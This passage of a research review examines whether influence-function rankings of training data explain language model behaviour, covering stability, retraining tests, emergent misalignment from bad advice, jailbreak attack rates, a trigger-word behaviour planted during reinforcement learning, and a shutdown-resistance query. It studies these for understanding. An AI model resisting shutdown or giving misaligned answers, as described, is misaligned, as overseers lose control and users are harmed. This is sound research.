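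Researchers with a scan of 10 million sequences could sample 100 queries and choose 20 passages for each: five from the ten highest-ranked, five from around rank 10,000, five at random from the whole scan, and five decoys that match the query's topic but have influence scores close to zero. Keyword search could find candidate decoys. All 20 passages should have the same length and no highlighting. Any cropping should follow a rule that ignores influence, because cropping around the most influential words would make the top passages look more relevant than the decoys.

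The researchers would shuffle the passages and tell readers in advance that some had little or no measured influence on the answer. Readers would rate how likely each passage was to have influenced the answer before describing any connection. For each query, the researchers would compare every top-ranked passage with every random one and count how often the top-ranked passage received the higher rating, with ties counting as half. A reader who could not tell the two kinds of passage apart would score about 50 percent. The same calculation works for any two groups of passages.

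The number of queries matters more than the number of readers, because some queries are much easier than others. If the scores for individual queries had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 100 queries would have to reach about 54 percent to differ significantly from guessing at the usual 5 percent level. With seven queries, as in the crowdworker study, it would have to reach about 69 percent.

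| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Readers rate top passages above those near rank 10,000, and these above random ones | Readers can see something that increases with influence |
| Readers rate top passages and those near rank 10,000 equally, and both above random ones | The top ten are a small selection from a much larger group of equally relevant passages |
| Readers rate top passages no higher than the topic-matched decoys | Readers recognise the topic but not the influence |
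| Readers rate top passages no higher than random ones | Readers cannot see what makes the top passages influential, or the scores are wrong |

Comparing the top ten passages with those around rank 10,000 matters most when influence is diffuse. If readers cannot tell the two sets apart, thousands of other passages could have looked just as convincing on the list. Anyone who found a theme by reading only the top ten would then need to check for it further down the ranking before using it as an explanation.

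Researchers could test such themes by showing readers whole lists instead of single passages. Readers would see a query with its own top ten passages, the top ten for an unrelated query, or ten random passages. They would then say what the ten had in common and whether that explained the answer. For the shutdown query, this would show how often people find a survival theme in lists that have nothing to do with the refusal. The scan already supplies the random passages and their scores, so the study would mainly need readers' time.

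## Repeated measurements: how stable the top of the ranking is

A blind test with decoys measures whether readers can see anything meaningful in a fixed ranking. But the ranking may change if researchers train the model again, switch to another attribution method or use slightly different queries. Each score is an estimate with some error, so choosing the ten highest of 10 million favours sequences whose errors happen to be large and positive.

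### The largest of many noisy scores

Suppose none of 10 million sequences has any influence, and every score is random error that follows a bell curve. The largest score would typically be about 5.3 standard deviations above zero, and the tenth largest about 4.8. A score of 5.3 would be overwhelming evidence of influence for one sequence chosen in advance, because chance produces a score that high only about once in 17 million tries, but a scan of 10 million sequences would nearly always produce a score of about that size by chance.

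This selection effect remains even when the sequences have real influence. If the true scores also follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread as the errors, the best estimate of a sequence's true score is half its measured score. The top ten would then look about twice as influential as they are, even though the errors average zero over the whole scan. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the list with one measurement and reporting the scores from a second with independent errors.

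A second measurement would also change which sequences appear on the list. The figures below assume that the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed.

| Correlation between two measurements | Shared part of the top 10 percent (1 million sequences) | Shared part of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | under 1% |
| 0.9 | 69% | about 26% |
| 0.99 | 90% | about 73% |

Two measurements that correlate at 0.9 look almost interchangeable, but their top tens would typically have only two or three sequences in common.

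### When the top is the most reliable part

The picture changes if true influence has a heavy tail and the errors do not. The highest scores are then too large for error to explain. For a power law with tail exponent a and bell-curve errors with standard deviation σ, a measured score x far out in the tail is too high by about

(a + 1) · σ² / x

With a = 1.28, a score of 5σ is about 9 percent too high and a score of 20σ is only 0.6 percent too high. The overestimate shrinks towards the top of the list, although most people would expect choosing a maximum to make it grow.

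The largest scores are also far apart. With a = 1.28, the first score is typically about 70 percent above the second, and the tenth is 8 percent above the eleventh. With a = 2.8, close to what Ruis and colleagues found, these gaps are about 28 and 3.5 percent. Errors of a few percent could therefore change which sequence comes tenth but would rarely change which comes first.

This argument is good if the errors at the top are small, but the usual accuracy check does not measure errors there. Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response function on 500 random training points. They fitted their power laws to the top 0.01 percent, and a random sample of 500 has only about a 1 in 20 chance of including any point from that range.

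### Errors that grow with the gradient

Errors are also likely to be larger at the top of the ranking. A score depends on the size of a sequence's gradient and on how well that gradient lines up with the query, so a large gradient magnifies any error in the estimated alignment. When gradient sizes are heavy-tailed, the errors in the scores are therefore heavy-tailed as well.

In a hypothetical scan, one sequence in 1,000 has an alignment of 0.1 with the query and the rest have none. The estimated alignments have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the relevant sequences stand out clearly before gradient size is taken into account. But if gradient sizes follow a power law with a = 2, regardless of relevance, about five in six of the highest-scoring sequences will be irrelevant. Looking only at the very top of the ranking doesn't help, because the scores of relevant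 and irrelevant sequences have the same tail exponent, so their proportions stay the same.

In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive errors that grow even faster for trajectory-based attribution, which follows an example's effect step by step through the recorded training run instead of starting from the finished model. The method treats each step as linear, which introduces an error at each step that grows with the square of the shift in the parameters. An example that moves the parameters twice as far has about twice the estimated effect but four times the error. On small image classifiers, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual size of the errors.

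The squared term matters most when single examples move the model noticeably, as they can in small training sets. One sequence in a pretraining corpus shifts the parameters so little that the squared term is probably negligible. Errors proportional to gradient size are the more likely problem in pretraining.

### Relative influence

Barshan and colleagues proposed a different ranking in 2020, which they called relative influence. One version divides a sequence's score by the size of the change it makes to the model's parameters:

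relative score(z) = score(z) / ‖(G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)‖

The double bars denote the vector's length. A relative score measures how much an extra copy would raise the completion's probability for a given amount of change to the model.

Suppose one page shifts the parameters by 10 units with an alignment of 0.05, and another shifts them by 1 unit with an alignment of 0.3. Their ordinary scores are 0.5 and 0.3, but their relative scores are 0.05 and 0.3, so the order reverses. Both orders are correct. The first page has more influence on this completion, but it also changes many unrelated outputs and will probably appear on many other top lists.

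Relative influence would fix the problem in the invented scan above, because it removes gradient size and leaves only alignment. But it would also discard real differences in effect, so a list of relative scores does not show which passages contributed most.

Dividing influence scores by gradient size can drastically reorder a ranking. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) estimated how 200 fine-tuning examples affected a model's refusals. The divided scores correlated at −0.80 with the undivided ones. Dividing by a positive number cannot change a score's sign, so the examples with larger scores probably had disproportionately large gradients. The researchers kept the undivided scores partly because dividing reversed the order they expected between refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so finding that order in the undivided scores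 is not independent support for their method.

### A change of method

Grosse and colleagues used both EK-FAC and the plain product of gradients to score a sample of 100,000 sequences for their 810-million-parameter model. One query completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". Under EK-FAC, 36 of the top 50 sequences contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of the top 50 under the plain product, so the two lists can share at most 24 sequences. The top sequence under EK-FAC was an article on Social Security that states the answer almost word for word, while the top sequence under the plain product was a page about airbags and salvage titles in used-car reports.

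The plain product also agreed less well with the proximal Bregman response function, so this comparison mainly shows that the curvature correction matters. Keywords are a rough guide to accuracy, because a simple word search could score 50 out of 50.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* covers a wider range, comparing 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, shared words or a separate embedding model, which turns similar texts into nearby vectors. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each pair of model and dataset.

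Rankings from different kinds of method agreed little, and the correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only between methods of the same kind, and even two gradient-based methods reached only 56 percent on a general instruction dataset.

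The paper concludes that plain gradients and a curvature-adjusted method agree on pairs of documents even though their full rankings barely correlate. However, the test fits the direction of the relationship separately for each query, so a method that ranked every document in reverse would score 100 percent. An accuracy of 75 percent on one query corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is close to zero, the direction probably differs between queries, and for some queries the top of one list would be near the bottom of the other.

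The researchers also compared top-five lists for the documents on which two methods agreed most. Even for these documents, plain gradients and keyword search shared only one of the five results on fact-tracing data, one on code and two on mathematics. Gradients and embeddings shared four on fact-tracing data, four on code and two on mathematics. Closely related methods can also differ. LoRIF and LoGRA retrieved the same top example for only 26.7 and 31.7 percent of queries on the two models that Li and colleagues tested.

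Two lists sometimes contained different passages of the same kind. For the fact-tracing document where gradients and embeddings agreed least, both lists still contained completions from the same semantic category. For one mathematics problem, however, the solutions in the gradient list broke the problem into parts, as the original did, while those in the list based on internal states did not.

### A new random seed

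Training is partly random because the starting parameters and the order of the data depend on a random seed. A new seed gives a different model, usually with similar abilities.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compares pairs of models that differ in their starting parameters, data order or batch size. For 200 test examples, the researchers scored every training example on both models and found the scores very sensitive to all three differences. They also measured how much the two models' top 10 percent of examples overlapped, and *Make Every Example Count* (2023) uses the same measure for language data. This is a lenient test of a top list. In a scan of 10 million sequences, the top 10 percent is a million, and two measurements can share most of those but few of their top ten.

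Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of two images of the same class. One image scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. Across several seeds, influence functions and two other methods, TRAK and TracIn, selected inconsistent sets of examples.

The f-INE method measures how easily a statistical test could tell training batches that contain an example from batches that do not. Its developers tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned three times on a standard instruction dataset with added biased answers on two subjects. Relative to their averages, f-INE's scores varied 64 percent less between runs than those of LESS, an earlier method. f-INE also placed more than 60 percent of the biased answers about Joe Biden in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with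 44 percent for LESS and 20 percent expected by chance.

These results come from the method's own developers and from only three runs. The 64 percent figure is for the whole dataset, where scores that average near zero can dominate a relative measure. Even with f-INE, up to 40 percent of the planted answers ranked outside the top fifth, so a top-ten list from either method would miss most of them.

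Rankings can change between seeds even when they are accurate. Panda and colleagues describe two harmful training examples with equal average effects. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percent, while removing the second raises it by 1 percent, but only in one run out of ten. An accurate ranking of a single run would therefore put the second example far ahead one time in ten and behind the first the other nine times. Researchers can explain one finished model with that model's scores, but they need scores that hold over many runs to say what a corpus tends to teach.

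Influence can be stable across seeds when each example has a large effect. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (2024) studies small sets of synthetic images designed to replace a much larger training set. The researchers retrained without each image in turn and found that the images' influences were highly correlated with those measured under a different seed. The influences also stayed fairly consistent when 100 real images replaced the other 99 synthetic ones. A pretraining sequence is a far smaller share of the training data, so chance differences between runs can more easily obscure its effect.

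No one appears to have repeated a large pretraining scan on a model trained with a new seed. The two large studies drew their top lists from one training run per model.

### Estimates compared with actual effects

A method that makes the same mistake every time can also produce stable scores. Deng and colleagues checked for this by leaving an example out of one training update, replaying the rest of the run and measuring the change in loss. Earlier trajectory-based methods assume the optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but developers now train most models with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects for models trained with AdamW.

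| Model and data | Learning rate | Estimate assuming SGD | Estimate matching AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimiser always helped, but the learning rate mattered just as much in several cases. Errors also built up over the steps after an example. The corrected method ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, but much less accurately for examples seen early. A top list from such a method is therefore most trustworthy for text the model saw late.

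These correlations cover ordinary examples as well as the most influential ones. With a correlation of 0.276, the ten highest estimates would probably include few of the ten largest true effects, unless those effects were much larger than the rest.

### A different set of prompts

Habibi and colleagues kept the model and the 200 training examples fixed and varied the prompts they used to measure influence. They first summarised the refusals of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a simple formula based on 75 internal features. Then they estimated how one training step on each example would change that formula.

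For two sets of harmful prompts, the rankings of the 200 examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.862. The two top 50s had 40 examples in common, compared with 12 or 13 expected by chance. This is an overlap of 0.667, measured as the number of shared examples divided by the number on at least one list. But the two sets contained 5,326 and 3,986 prompts from the same pool of 5,500, so they shared at least 3,812 prompts. A third set, which mixed harmful and harmless prompts, gave lower correlations of 0.627 to 0.721 with the other two.

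The researchers also drew three smaller sets of 2,000 harmful prompts, and the rankings were much less stable with these. The difference in average influence between refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even which type of training example appeared more influential depended on the choice of prompts.

Most top lists are computed from a single prompt and completion. Line breaks alone noticeably changed the scores that Ruis and colleagues measured, so researchers should at least repeat a scan with reworded queries.

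### Passages, categories and the shape of the distribution

Claims about a single passage are the least likely to hold when the seed or method changes. The most likely exception is a passage that scores several times higher than the next one and keeps its lead in a second measurement. A passage in tenth place has a score close to those of many others, so small errors could put any of them in its place.

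The share of passages in each category should be more stable than the ranks of individual passages, because errors in individual scores partly cancel when researchers count many passages. Suppose 40 percent of the influential sequences in a scan concern AI and each list is a random draw from them. A list of ten would usually contain between one and seven sequences about AI, and a list of 500 would usually contain between 180 and 220, or 36 to 44 percent. But counting more passages does not remove a bias that affects all of them. In the inflation example, keywords appeared in 72 percent of the top 50 under EK-FAC and 20 percent under the plain product. A claim about categories therefore needs support from more than one method as well as more than one run.

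The shape of the distribution is the result most likely to repeat, though possibly for the wrong reason. Normally distributed errors don't change the exponent of a heavy tail, though they inflate the positive mass lower down. Errors that scale with gradient size can also leave the exponent unchanged. In the invented scan, for example, a second run could reproduce the same curve with a top list that was again mostly irrelevant.

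If gradient size were the whole explanation, every query on a given model would have roughly the same tail exponent. Grosse and colleagues fitted exponents from 1.1 to above 2 for their eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, a much wider range than sampling error would produce, so the shape of the tail must depend partly on the query.

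## Retraining experiments: whether the top examples carry the behaviour

A list of top examples can stay largely the same with a new seed and a new method and still fail to predict how the model would behave without those examples. Checking this requires a retraining test. Researchers published several in 2026, mostly on fine-tuning data, where training many times is practical. They usually removed or changed hundreds or thousands of examples at once, so the results depend on how the effects of single examples combine.

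### Why the scores of single documents need not add up

An influence score estimates the effect of a small change to the training corpus while the rest stays the same. Suppose m documents state the same fact in different words, and together they raise the log-probability of the right answer by log(1 + m). Each further document adds less than the one before. With 100 documents, the total increase is log(101), or about 4.6. Removing one reduces that increase by log(101/100), or about 0.01, so each document scores about 0.01 and the hundred scores sum to about 1.

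| Documents removed | Sum of their scores | Actual fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 90 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.6 |

The sum is accurate for small removals, but it falls far short for large ones, because each removal makes the remaining documents matter more.

A list of top examples can also leave out the fact that appears most often in the corpus. An influence function measures the slope of the support curve, which is 1/(1 + m) here. Suppose the corpus also contains ten unrelated documents, each the only one of its kind and each giving a tenth as much support, 0.1 × log(1 + m) with m = 1. Each of these scores 0.05, five times as much as any of the hundred documents that repeat the fact, so they fill the top ten. Yet removing all ten would reduce support by only 0.7, compared with 4.6 for removing the hundred.

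The logarithm is an invented example, but any curve that flattens as documents accumulate has the same effect. Scores can also add up to more than the total effect. If an answer depends on both a document that names a person's employer and another that gives the employer's address, removing either one removes the whole effect, so adding the two scores counts it twice.

### What repetition and lookalike documents do to a ranking

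Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods under repetition in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. In one task, every fact assigned a fixed output to a made-up function. In the other, a rule sorted objects into two queues by a single property. For instance, a suitcase went to the Birch queue if it had a red strap and otherwise to the Cedar queue.

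The researchers used 50 facts and varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. They asked each function question in a format that did not appear in the documents that stated the facts, and had each method rank the training documents. For a fact stated in N documents, recall was the share of those documents ranked in the top N. A random ranking would score about 2 percent.

On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 90 percent with one document per fact to below 10 percent with 50 documents. EK-FAC's fell from 70 to 45 percent, and every other gradient-based method stayed below 35 percent. On the sorting-rule task, no gradient-based method exceeded 32 percent. A simple keyword search did well on both tasks because function names and property words link each question to the right documents.

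Yu and colleagues also added distractors, short documents in the same format as the questions but about an irrelevant function. With one distractor for every fact document, TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero at every level of repetition, so its top lists contained almost none of the documents the model had learned the answer from. EK-FAC's recall also fell.

The number of passes over each document changed along with repetition. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000 (double with distractors), so a model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were 50. Some of the fall in recall may come from the smaller number of passes.

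Influence scores can be accurate even when recall is low. When 50 documents state a fact, removing one may change very little. Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state the fact, and most readers assume a top list shows those documents.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to individual tokens. Under the ordinary training loss, a token's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.5 for a token predicted at 50 percent and 0.01 for one predicted at 99 percent. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient, and less predictable words dominate it. In one sorting document, the names of the items scored highest, rather than the queue they belonged in, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500.

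They tried two changes. The first computed gradients from the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), which removes the 1 − p factor. The second scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. On the function task with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the plain product of gradients had a recall of 1 percent. Scoring by the top ten tokens alone raised recall to 30 percent, the new loss alone raised it to 35 percent, and the two together raised it to 100 percent.

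The changed score no longer estimates the effect of adding one more copy of a document, but it is better at finding documents that matter as a group. On FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of factual questions, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds and measured how far accuracy fell. The figures are for the largest number of documents removed.

| Method | Fall in accuracy, usual score | Fall in accuracy, changed score |
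|---|---|---|
| TRAK (new loss only) | 8% | 40% |
| Plain product of gradients (both changes) | 7% | 23% |
| EK-FAC (both changes) | 30% | 46% |

For all three methods, removing certain lower-ranked documents together did more damage than removing the documents at the top of the usual ranking.

### Filtering bad advice by influence

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all the bad examples contribute equally to it.

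They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about careers, then repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. To measure misalignment, they collected ten answers to each of 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 9, and ratings below 3 counted as misaligned. They computed the influence scores by contrasting better and worse answers to the same question, so the scores measure how far an example pushes the model towards harmful answers, not just towards giving advice.

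They then removed a fifth of the examples (1,180) and retrained with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order for each setting. For comparison, they also filtered by ratings from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. These are the results for career advice.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
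| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| Fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Influence scores also helped predict the effect of examples in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. Training on the most influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth of the data, and training on the least influential group gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rates for the other eight groups broadly followed the scores, though not perfectly.

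The experiments also show that the effects of the examples are far from additive. The original model gave misaligned answers less than 5 percent of the time. Training on all the bad advice raised that rate by about 40 points, and training on a random 5 percent of it, or 295 examples, raised the rate at least as much. If the effects were additive, twenty such slices would raise the rate by about 800 points. Yet removing a random 20 percent of the bad advice barely changed the rate.

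This redundancy limits what the filtering can achieve. A model trained without the most influential fifth still gave misaligned answers about 40 percent of the time. Training on the least influential examples alone also produced a misaligned model. Part of the difference between groups comes from how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on the least influential fifth, it gave bad advice in the original subject just under 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent after training on everything.

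None of these experiments tests a list of only ten examples. If the 1,180 most influential examples contributed equally to the 5-point fall, ten of them would account for about 0.04 points, far too little to detect in 12 runs. The most selective test trained on the top 1 percent, or 59 examples, repeated until the model had received as many updates as usual. Training on these examples reproduced most of the misalignment, while training on the bottom 1 percent barely raised it.

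### Different models, different influential examples

Paulo and colleagues repeated the filtering on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For every model, removing the most influential fifth left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth.

The models disagreed about which examples those were. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, some correlations were negative. Scores from two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance differences in training do not explain the disagreement. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the gap between the two kinds of removal was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Scores from models in the same family did not transfer consistently better than scores from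 models in another family.

A claim such as "these examples cause misalignment" should therefore name the model, because the examples ranked near the top for one model may have much less effect on another, even when both become misaligned on the same data.

### Useful scores and an explanation that failed

Paulo and colleagues printed the ten most and ten least influential career examples. In the most influential ones, the assistant tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to lead research at NASA, and tells someone returning to work to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential ones are milder. The assistant recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, and tells someone moving to Amsterdam that coffee shops are good places to network.

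The researchers tested whether the most absurd and confident advice causes the misalignment. They had an AI judge rate every example for wrongness, potential for harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence score. The researchers write that they have no convincing hypothesis about what makes an example influential.

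Another theme, advice to skip courses or certifications, appears in four of the ten most influential examples but also in two of the ten least influential. Its presence near the top is therefore weak evidence that contempt for education drives the effect. Readers of an ordinary top list could not make this comparison because they never see the bottom of the ranking.

Scores can therefore be good enough to select data even when nobody can explain them. Showing that a filter works supports the ranking, but not any theme a researcher sees in the top examples. To test a theme, researchers have to select examples by the theme itself and retrain, as Paulo and colleagues did with their rubric.

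Even a very accurate label can be a worse guide than an influence score for choosing which examples to remove. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top fifth, because some bad examples affect the model more than others.

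In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) also built a filter that worked but did not test their explanation of why, this time on a much larger dataset. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. They computed the scores with a simplified version of LoRIF that omits the curvature correction and uses only the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then removed the top fifth, about 188,000 examples, and fine-tuned three models with three seeds each. To test safety, they attacked each model by adding an optimised string of text to harmful requests.

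| Model | Attack success, all data | Attack success, gradient filter | Attack success, AI judge's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

The AI judge had rated each example's content for safety, and removing the worst-rated fifth of the examples made little difference. The gradient filter worked on all three model families even though its scores came from one small Qwen model. A ranking can therefore transfer well enough for bulk filtering even if the top ten examples would differ between models.

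Reddy and colleagues then looked for patterns in what the filter had removed and found disproportionately many mathematics examples with Python error messages, word problems that carry quantities through a series of sentences, and simple requests to write a function. They suggest that direct examples like these may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but call the patterns "suggestive rather than established". They also propose the right test, which is to remove only the examples with Python errors, retrain and measure attack success again.

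### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports much weaker results from deletion. The researchers studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from a Tülu 3 mixture and scored each example by its influence on 300 suitable refusals. They then took the top 1,600 and the bottom 1,600, which is 2.5 percent of the data at each end, and changed each group in four ways:

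- They deleted the examples.
- They doubled their weight in training.
- They kept each question but replaced the answer with one of 80 stock abstentions.
- They kept each question but replaced the answer with one of 20 stock statements of willingness to comply.

Each experiment retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order, and compared the result with that of making the same change to random examples.

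If the scores were right, doubling the top examples or deleting the bottom ones would make the model abstain more, and the reverse changes would make it abstain less. Neither happened reliably, and some changes had the opposite effect. Varying the weight or number of examples produced no consistent trend.

Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced answers with abstentions.

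| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Top 1,600 rewritten | Bottom 1,600 rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples raised abstention more than rewriting random ones in every case, though only slightly more for the bottom of Gemma's ranking. Some of the extra abstentions were mistakes. When the researchers rewrote the bottom examples for OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77 to 68 percent.

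Deleting and rewriting have different effects because deleting an example only removes its push on the model, while rewriting it also adds a new one. Suppose an example's original answer pushes abstention down by 0.1 and a stock abstention in its place would push it up by 0.9. Deletion then raises abstention by 0.1 and rewriting raises it by 1.0. Deletion also leaves more than 62,000 other examples, many of which may teach the same thing as the deleted ones, whereas 1,600 rewritten answers all push toward abstention.

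The researchers checked part of this explanation by scoring the rewritten answers while holding the model and curvature fixed. Scores for examples from the bottom of the ranking changed the most, going from negative to positive. Both ends of the ranking also contained unusually many questions that have no answer. In one of the top examples, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines. In an example from the bottom, the assistant confidently compares two pieces of music when it should probably have said it did not know. The choice between answering and abstaining matters in these questions, so they are useful for teaching the model a new behaviour.

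Choosing places by influence does not always work better than choosing them at random. The researchers repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with OLMo2-7B. The table shows the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are safer. With the unchanged data, the model scored 84.1 percent.

| Change | Top 1,600 | Bottom 1,600 | Random 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
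| Weight doubled | 81.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| Rewritten as refusals | 85.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Rewritten as compliance | 41.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |

Deleting the examples at either end of the ranking gave the same score, and doubling their weights moved the score in the wrong direction at both ends. Rewriting the top examples as compliance had by far the largest effect. But on a different set of harmful prompts, from WildJailbreak, nearly all of the effect came from the new answers and very little from the choice of examples. Rewriting random examples as compliance lowered the score from 79.2 to 34.6 percent, and rewriting the top ones lowered it to 33.4 percent.

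A successful rewrite does not show that the original example caused the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* makes this point, noting that the influence score predicts the effect of reweighting the original answer, not the effect of replacing it. Testing whether the top examples explain the behaviour requires deleting them, and deletion gave inconsistent results here.

Three differences may explain why deletion worked for Paulo and colleagues. They removed 20 percent of the data instead of 2.5 percent, every example in their dataset taught some form of the behaviour, and they averaged over 12 retrained models, which makes a small effect easier to see. Reddy and colleagues also removed 20 percent of their data. For smaller removals, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites two earlier studies in which removing influential examples had little more effect than removing random ones. One is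 a July 2026 post by Rosser and Lee. A commenter who tried a quick replication could not reproduce one of the post's initial results, possibly because the questions differed.

### A confirmed cause and an unconfirmed ranking

Even when retraining confirms that a set of examples caused a behaviour, a ranking may have found them for the wrong reason. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training strengthens the ones that earn rewards. Nautiyal gave extra reward to some early answers that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT", to teach the model to produce it whenever a prompt mentioned "frobnitz".

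In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the boosted answers lowered the rate of the planted behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of random answers did not change the rate. The boosted answers were therefore a cause of the behaviour, and it remained to test whether attribution methods could find them.

Ranking answers by gradient similarity mainly identified the steps in which the model learned anything at all, and so did ranking them by gradient size alone, which takes no account of the planted behaviour. When Nautiyal took as many top-ranked answers as there were boosted ones, 38 to 42 percent of those chosen by similarity were boosted, as were 39 to 42 percent of those chosen by size, compared with about 9 percent expected by chance. Among the steps in which the model learned something, no method came more than about 3 percentage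 points above chance, partly because the recorded gradients combined all the answers in a step.

The study is small, and the failure is partly due to how reinforcement learning scales its updates. But the study's control is useful for any retraining test. Researchers who show that removing the top examples changes a behaviour should also test removing the examples with the largest gradients, because large gradients alone might explain the change.

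### Experiments on pretraining text about AI

Fine-tuning experiments cannot directly test the idea that stories about AI in the pretraining data taught assistants to resist shutdown. Experiments such as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) vary the pretraining text about AI and measure the model's conduct. If models trained on more text about hostile machines behave worse, and the rest of their training was identical, then the text caused the difference. How much this explains an existing assistant's behaviour depends on whether the experiment used realistic amounts and kinds of text, and on whether the effect persists after fine-tuning.

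Some effects of pretraining data survive further training. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* removed text relevant to biological risks from the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject. All the models improved on a test of hazardous knowledge, but those trained on filtered data still scored noticeably lower than the others. The test measured knowledge rather than behaviour, and a tendency to resist shutdown may be easier or harder to train away than ignorance of biology.

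Even a strong result from a pretraining experiment would not validate a particular top list, because such an experiment changes a whole category of text at once. The category could matter through many thousands of passages with tiny scores each, as in the worked case of the hundred documents. If someone replaced the ten passages on the shutdown list with ten other stories about AI, the experiment would support the new list equally well. It also would not show whether the survival stories and legal disputes on the original list had any effect.

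### Testing a list for a single answer

No retraining test has checked a list like the one for the shutdown query. The largest models in the filtering experiments had 14 billion parameters, compared with 52 billion for the model behind the shutdown list. Most of the published experiments changed fine-tuning data, where one of 5,900 examples is a far larger share than one sequence in a pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already has most of its abilities, so these experiments provide little evidence about the text that produced those abilities.

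They also measured average rates over many questions. A filter can lower a misalignment rate from 45 to 40 percent even if its scores are badly wrong for some questions, because the errors partly cancel. A list of top training examples is a claim about a single output, so its errors can't cancel across questions.

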